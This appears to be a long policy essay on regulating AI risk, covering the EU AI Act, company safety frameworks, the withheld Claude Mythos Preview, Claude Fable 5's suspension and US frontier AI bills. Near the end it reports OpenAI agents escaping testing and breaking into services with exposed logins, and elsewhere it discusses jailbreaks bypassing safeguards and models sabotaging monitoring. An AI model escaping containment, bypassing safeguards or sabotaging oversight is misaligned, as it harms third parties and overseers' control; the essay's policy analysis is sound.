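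The case against broad categories is weaker. Judging each system separately would require evidence that often doesn't exist until the system is in use, and most of it would come from a provider that benefits from a low rating. Categories impose needless paperwork on some harmless tools, but for most uses in Annex III, a high-risk label leads to a self-assessment rather than a ban. A regulator who looked only at applications would also have to deal separately with every product built on a general-purpose model that can help design a weapon.

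Ebers, following the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, lists four possible goals of risk regulation: eliminating risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balancing it against cost. Ebers reads the Act as an attempt at the last, but the text contains traces of all four. Article 5 aims to eliminate certain risks. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, but also requires design changes as far as "technically feasible". The preamble calls for proportionate rules. Each goal would imply a different duty for a provider that could make its hiring tool slightly fairer at enormous cost.

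Vargas and De Gregorio explain the lack of empirical evidence differently. They argue that EU digital law has moved away from scientific assessment and now judges risks by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. European digital laws of the past decade don't formally invoke the precautionary principle or follow the Commission's conditions of 2000, which began with a scientific evaluation. They say harms such as lost privacy are too diffuse for laboratory methods, and a few large companies hold most of the information. Lawmakers responded by making those companies assess their own effects on people's rights.

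This describes the Act well, but it exaggerates the difference between digital harms and physical ones. Researchers can measure some discrimination quite precisely, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It is also awkward that a law meant to limit private power gives companies the first say on how much harm to people's rights is acceptable.

### The option of not using AI

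Ebers wants the law to give more weight to AI's benefits, while the legal scholar Margot Kaminski worries about the opposite bias. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that regulators who focus on risk usually try to make a technology fit for use and seldom ask whether it should be used at all. She also argues that risk regulation works best on quantifiable harms and can make policy choices look technical.

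Article 9 supports this reading. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Better design would not help if applicants objected to being ranked by a machine at all, or if no amount of retraining could make video interviews a reliable guide to someone's character. The more fundamental a problem is, the easier it is to argue that it falls outside the provider's risk assessment.

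However, lawmakers did consider refusing some uses of AI when they wrote Article 5. They decided that no safeguard would make it acceptable to monitor workers' emotions for ordinary management purposes, and in 2026 they added two more bans. The Act therefore allows refusal, but mainly of whole categories of use and through a political decision. An employer may decline to buy a hiring tool, but the Act doesn't require employers to explain why they need one.

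In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that high-risk AI should be unlawful by default until its developer justifies it to a licensing authority. The developer would have to show that the system has a legitimate purpose and is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. Malgieri and Pasquale see the Act as a first step towards such a regime and want to widen its scope and make the justification more public.

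The developer of the hiring tool would still produce the evidence, but a licensing authority would judge it, which would remove the main weakness of self-assessment. The argument for licensing is especially strong where the people at risk cannot opt out, and job applicants rarely can. Setting the standard of proof would be difficult because no hiring method is free of error. An authority that took "not inaccurate" literally could never approve anything, much as no crop could satisfy the Philippine court's demand for full certainty. It would need a benchmark, such as the performance of trained recruiters, and enough staff to review thousands of systems. Otherwise, a backlog of license applications could become an unofficial ban, as it did for modified crops in Europe.

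### Putting a number on discrimination

All these proposals require someone to decide how bad a violation of rights is. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women with the same range of qualifications apply for jobs, and employers have 1,000 interviews to offer. A fair process would give each group about 500. The tool selects 600 men and 400 women, so about 100 fewer women get an interview than under a fair process, or 2% of the women who applied.

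The probability is therefore easy to estimate, but the severity is hard to estimate. If one interview in five leads to a job, the women lose 20 jobs, and an economist could put a value on the lost wages. But men gain the same 20 jobs. Adding up the gains and losses would show no harm, even though equality law exists to prevent this kind of outcome.

Suppose human recruiters would have chosen 650 men and 350 women. Switching to the tool reduces the number of women who lose an interview from 150 to 100. Ebers wants regulators to count this sort of benefit, but it doesn't make the tool lawful. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a disadvantage must serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If the provider could close the gap without choosing worse candidates, the remaining disadvantage is unnecessary, even though the recruiters disadvantaged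 women more.

The severity also depends on facts that the provider of a single tool may not know. If someone applies to ten employers and has an independent 10% chance of an interview with each, their chance of getting at least one is 65%. If all ten employers use the same tool and it ranks that person the same way every time, the chance could fall to 10%, although each employer's figures would look the same as before.

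Providers can still use numbers to find a gap that no single applicant could see and to compare which of two designs discriminates less, and authorities can check those numbers. Deciding whether a loss of 100, 50 or five interviews is acceptable also takes judgment. Under Article 9 the provider makes that decision first, and an authority or court may consider it only after the tool has rejected people.

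## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds its model

The maker of a hiring tool in Europe judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the AI Act lists what it must examine. American developers of frontier models have largely decided for themselves what to examine. Anthropic has twice been stricter than any law required. In May 2025 it added safeguards against biological weapons to a new model without having established that the model needed them. In April 2026 it withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, and within three days the US government had forced that model offline.

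### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous abilities, explains how the company tests for them, and sets out the safeguards it will add if a model has them. The point at which an ability calls for more safeguards is a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
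- It could stand in for the few hundred experts who are able to develop new kinds.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

The policy recommends that any developer whose model passes a threshold make "a strong argument" that the model is safe enough. For the first threshold, the argument must cover both users and people who steal the model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. The policy attaches no probability to words such as "significantly", so at Anthropic the standard of proof is whatever persuades the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

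OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release once a model's abilities count as "High". If they become "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". An internal committee reviews the safety case.

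All three companies therefore produce the evidence about their own models and then judge it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that third parties would ideally judge it.

### "We cannot rule it out"

A safety case for a model usually takes one of two forms. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, because it fails at some necessary step even when skilled testers try hard to get it to succeed. Or the developer can accept that the model is able to cause the harm and argue that safeguards will stop people from using that ability.

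If the tests don't settle the first argument, the developer can say only that it cannot rule the danger out, which doesn't show that the model is either dangerous or safe. The next step then depends on the default. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was well short of each threshold. If staff could not make that case, the model got the stronger safeguards.

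This put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was harmless, as strong precaution would. But failing to meet that burden led to extra safeguards rather than a ban. The developer could then release the model based on the second argument, which needs its own evidence because having a good reason to install a filter doesn't show that the filter works.

The first argument is also becoming harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that "confidently ruling out" one of its thresholds for automated research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

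### Claude Opus 4 and 153 novices

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it said it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model passed the threshold for biological weapons. It had not determined that the model did. In one of its tests, people planning how to acquire such a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic therefore tightened its security against theft of the model's weights and switched on classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers on a narrow range of weapons topics. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent two months later, also without definitive evidence.

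The best public evidence on whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards comes from a trial that began a month after the launch. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The volunteers had eight weeks for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

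The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of AI users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

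The headline result is weaker than it looks because fewer participants finished than the researchers had planned for (19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group). As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

The result counts against the fear that mid-2025 models would turn ordinary students into capable virologists. The volunteers were fairly similar to the people described in Anthropic's first threshold, since most were undergraduates and about four in five studied science or engineering. The result also suggests that written plans, which Anthropic had scored, are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab.

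But the trial provides little evidence about an exceptionally able user, a team with some training, or a later model. It did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials or equip a laboratory, where it might help more or less than it did with the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which the safeguards were meant to address.

The trial also doesn't show that the safeguards were needless. Anthropic had to decide in May, before the volunteers began their lab work. The classifiers blocked questions that few people ask, and the harm they guarded against could have been a pandemic. This was close to a textbook case of weak precaution, a limited, low-burden measure that the company could revise later. The same evidence would have been a much poorer reason to keep Opus 4 off the market altogether.

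### The promise to stop

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the main thing it removed was the unconditional promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

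Anthropic's reason was competition. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The current policy promises a delay in only two situations, and both concern models that have passed the fourth threshold, for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
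- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other circumstances Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing, so a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon would not by itself trigger a promised delay. The two promises also depend on good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If it cannot tell how close or how careful competitors are, it has not promised to wait, so uncertainty about them favours going ahead.

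In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will rely instead on arguments it finds reasonable. He would still rather Anthropic withdraw a promise openly than break it quietly.

This argument needs an estimate of what the rival would do, as the earlier example of a careless rival showed. Anthropic has at least committed to supplying one by publishing a comparison with its competitors if it relies on the argument while thinking that the industry's overall risk is high. The board and an independent trust that oversees the company must approve any decision in which the argument plays a major role. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has passed the fourth threshold and the public report has large gaps.

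### Project Glasswing

Six weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The policy did not require this, because none of its four thresholds concerns hacking.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running that system. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model could also write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack, mostly without human help. Anthropic expected other developers' models to match these abilities soon and wanted defenders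 to fix as many flaws as possible first.

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. The purpose of the delay was to give defenders time to patch software and Anthropic time to build and test those safeguards.

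Outside tests confirmed much of the claim about hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that the model was more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

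The research group Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

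The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

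The seven months also indicate how long withholding a model can help. If other developers' best models only kept to the trend, they would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026, whether or not Anthropic released it.

### Publicity and privileged access

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". A limited release would also suit a company that did not have enough computers to serve everyone, and Anthropic later limited subscribers' use of the model's successor partly for that reason.

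These motives are plausible, but they don't show that the danger was invented. Epoch AI, which had no product to sell here, concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype and that wide access would probably force defenders to patch much faster. A stronger criticism is that the public had to take the decision on trust in April, because most of the independent evidence came later.

The objection that access was unequal is harder to answer. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, says the arrangement departed from how companies had released such models before. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. Some of them, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security software and so gained a tool that smaller competitors lacked. Two others, Amazon and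 Google, are investors in Anthropic.

Choosing large companies made sense for security, since fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. Such fixes help a hospital less if it runs old or custom-made software, and attackers can study an update to learn what it fixed. Anthropic could have answered the objection by publishing its criteria and accepting applications. It moved in that direction in October 2026, when it opened three tiers of access to qualified security professionals.

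### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient.

The new safeguards were classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also keeps the traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Glasswing members got the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the restrictions on hacking.

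Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were too strict. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they caught most questions about biology and chemistry, so a student with an innocent question about enzymes would often get the weaker model. They blocked far more harmless questions than the 2025 filters, which had covered only a narrow set of weapons questions. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner.

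The evidence that the safeguards worked came mainly from people who tried to break them. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If every hour of trying has the same chance of success, the formula that RAND applied to self-driving cars gives 95% confidence only that such testers would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. A hundred equally skilled attackers might then find as many as 12 in a 40-hour week.

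Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. Its safety case therefore depended on noticing misuse and reacting in time, which would not work for an open-weight model.

### Thirty days for the government

The federal government already had some access to unreleased models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after release. Officials could report what they found, but the companies still decided whether to release a model.

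President Trump issued an order on 2 June 2026, a week before the launch of Fable 5, that added a second voluntary scheme. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

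This period ends when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, though many summaries describe it as 30 days before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define these partners, and that developers will have to ask the government whether their models are covered because the test is classified. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

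The order changes who learns about a model's hacking abilities, and when. This could be valuable because officials and chosen partners can start repairing software earlier. But it does not change the answers to the four questions about regulation. A developer that shows the government nothing may still release its model, and the order expressly says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Nobody has to prove that a model is safe. The classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, not which are safe enough to release. The order also creates no power to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the scheme could still become a foundation for stronger oversight.

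Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped a release in another way, by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

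For those weeks the default was reversed, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell its model again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though the order had not made this kind of approval compulsory. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the government has no set process for approving frontier models.

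## Disclosure laws and approval bills for frontier models

When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no statute specified what Anthropic had to prove to bring it back online. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier model developers to publish and report information, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Some bills in Congress would require that permission. The best known would require developers to submit their models for testing, but it does not specify what result a model must achieve before release.

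### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

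| What a large developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| A report on each new model, including its risk assessments | At or before release | The public |
| A summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
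| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or the police or another safety agency in the 24-hour cases |

Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks, so the main change for them is that breaking their own framework is now illegal. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

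SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. A developer could find a substantial risk of catastrophe, publish that assessment, and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed it.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut down every copy under their control. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), CCIA, a technology industry association, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and "not appropriately risk based". Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

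SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Size is easier to defend as a trigger for a report than for a ban, because a needless report wastes some staff time, while a needless ban keeps a product from everyone. But a fixed threshold misses any dangerous model that takes less computing to train. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the problem of drafting a definition broad enough to cover dangerous models but narrow enough not to burden fairly harmless ones.

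### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a prohibition much like the one in SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote at the time that the Act "would bar model releases that pose certain risks". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

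The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the Act. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

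Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An outside auditor could catch gaps like those EU officials found in companies' chemical dossiers. However, an auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework will not discover that the framework is too weak. Newsom has since signed two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

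Two policy institutes published reports on these laws in the autumn of 2026, and both broadly approve. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes a division of labour in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

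So far, California relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step", but write that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the group that wrote the report has since joined Anthropic, a frontier developer, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

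### A federal test without a pass mark

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that looks much stricter, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It has the same trigger of 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme, and every developer of such a model would have to take part. Developers would hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Testers would try to break the safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers, and each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

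Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes this as a fine for operating without "government clearance", but the bill does not require clearance. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for. If testers reported that a model readily explained how to make nerve gas, nothing in the bill would stop the developer from releasing it the next day. The bill sets no standard of proof because developers must provide evidence but don't have to prove anything before deploying a model.

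The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test. If a developer counts as taking part once it hands over the model, the bill would hardly delay anyone. If it counts only when the testers are done, a slow department could hold back a model indefinitely without giving a reason, as the EU did with modified crops. The 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law had the opposite fault, since a drug was approved automatically if officials didn't respond in time. Any approval regime for AI needs both a deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it.

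S. 2938 makes more sense as a way to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is favourable and identifies only small problems with the bill. MIRI is a research institute that campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence. *S. 2938* from Legisletter, which tracks bills, lists no progress since the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

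Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, announced in July 2026, has a similar structure. It would require testing before deployment, but if the results were bad, the director of the National Security Agency could only issue guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

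### Bills that could stop a model

On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a stronger proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before AI systems "are used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous systems. The institute credits Hamza Chaudhry as the author and names no member of Congress as a sponsor, so this appears to be a model bill that has not yet been introduced.

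Two of the bill's features would change the default and the burden of proof. First, a developer could not use an untested system, and the word "used" seems to cover work inside the developer's own company as well as public release. Second, the bill would ban some systems regardless of their safeguards. How strict the rest of the bill would be depends on what a model must do to pass the test. For instance, someone must decide whether a model passes if a skilled team needs 300 hours to break its safeguards. The White House would probably oppose a strict test. It has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and make the country less competitive with China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

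A Senate draft had better prospects in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. It was apparently the bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who described the senators' bill as the only one with a chance before 2027.

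Federal officials would need evidence to use a blocking power, and the state laws are one of the few sources of it. If Congress removed the reporting duties in those laws without replacing them, officials might gain the power to stop a dangerous model without the reports they would need to identify it.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers models after release. Regulators could respond to a threat by slowing a model down, restricting access, suspending it or shutting it down completely, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Companies would also have to preserve records, including the model's weights, for investigators. With this range of responses, regulators would not have to choose between doing nothing and switching off a service that hospitals may depend on. As with any recall, however, these measures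 could not reach copies of open-weight models.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill of its own in October, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which summarises a Politico report based on three people familiar with the effort. The draft would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

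The procedure would have three steps:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess developers and their models periodically. Developers may pay them, but not according to the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of this kind tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

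Critics accused Anthropic of setting an acceptable body count, but its draft uses the same numbers as California's SB 53, and nobody reads that law as permitting deaths below the threshold. In SB 53 the numbers determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas in Anthropic's draft they are part of what the government must establish before it can act. The burden of proof would therefore be on the regulator, as it was for benzene in American workplaces.

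The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. Suppose evaluators think there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but a judge might reasonably say that a 1% chance at some unknown date is not imminent. The reported terms of Anthropic's draft include nothing like the sliding scale in the leaded petrol ruling, under which a lower probability is enough if the harm is worse.

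Anthropic would benefit from a high bar for suspending models, since in June it lost two models for more than two weeks to export controls that no judge had reviewed. The draft would also stop other federal departments from suspending a model under the same framework, and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Still, it offers a public test and an independent person to apply it, which were both missing in June. Congress could keep the judge and the registered evaluators but replace "imminent" with a standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity.

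### The White House accord

President Trump opposes federal legislation and has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". These are almost certainly the same document, because the date, signatories and subject match. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI.

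The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in independent assessors and have a board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

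The accord addresses monitoring inside companies, which a check at release would miss. But a company that breaks its promise faces no fine, and outsiders may never learn of the breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government had also kept the details of a voluntary testing framework private that August, which annoyed smaller developers.

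### Britain's missing powers

Britain has no equivalent of SB 53. Its AI Security Institute has tested some of the most capable models, including Mythos Preview, but it cannot refuse a developer permission to sell one. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), which lists gaps in the country's rules. Developers do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, and the government lacks powers to halt a deployment.

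These gaps call for different laws. Requiring developers to supply evidence would bring Britain roughly in line with California, while a power to halt deployment would go further than any of the American state laws. Either would be useful without the other, but a minister who could halt deployment and had no right to evidence would have to rely on news reports or on what developers chose to share. Select committees can only make recommendations, so the decision rests with the government and Parliament.

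### Harm before release

A check at public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes before outsiders get it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. They were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. An agency that reviewed models only for public release would not yet have reviewed these agents.

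The problem is general, because a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do. Kourilsky raised the same difficulty about recombinant DNA, and the scientists at Asilomar answered it with containment. But an AI agent trying to finish a task, unlike a weakened bacterium, may find and exploit flaws in the software that confines it. Developers also use new models for their own coding and experiments before anyone outside has access. These models may be able to reach the company's servers, its safety monitoring and the weights of other models. If a model sabotages them or lets a thief in, withholding it from the public afterwards won't prevent the harm.

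The disclosure laws are stricter about internal use than S. 2938, one of the supposedly tougher bills. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models and to send the state regular summaries. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban doesn't apply to internal use. A model could still be tested early under the bill, because any developer that has started a training run must take part in its testing programme.

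A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside SB 53's 15-day rule. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would close this gap. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a loss of control would count under that bill even without deaths or financial damage, and interprets this to include any model that escapes its test environment.

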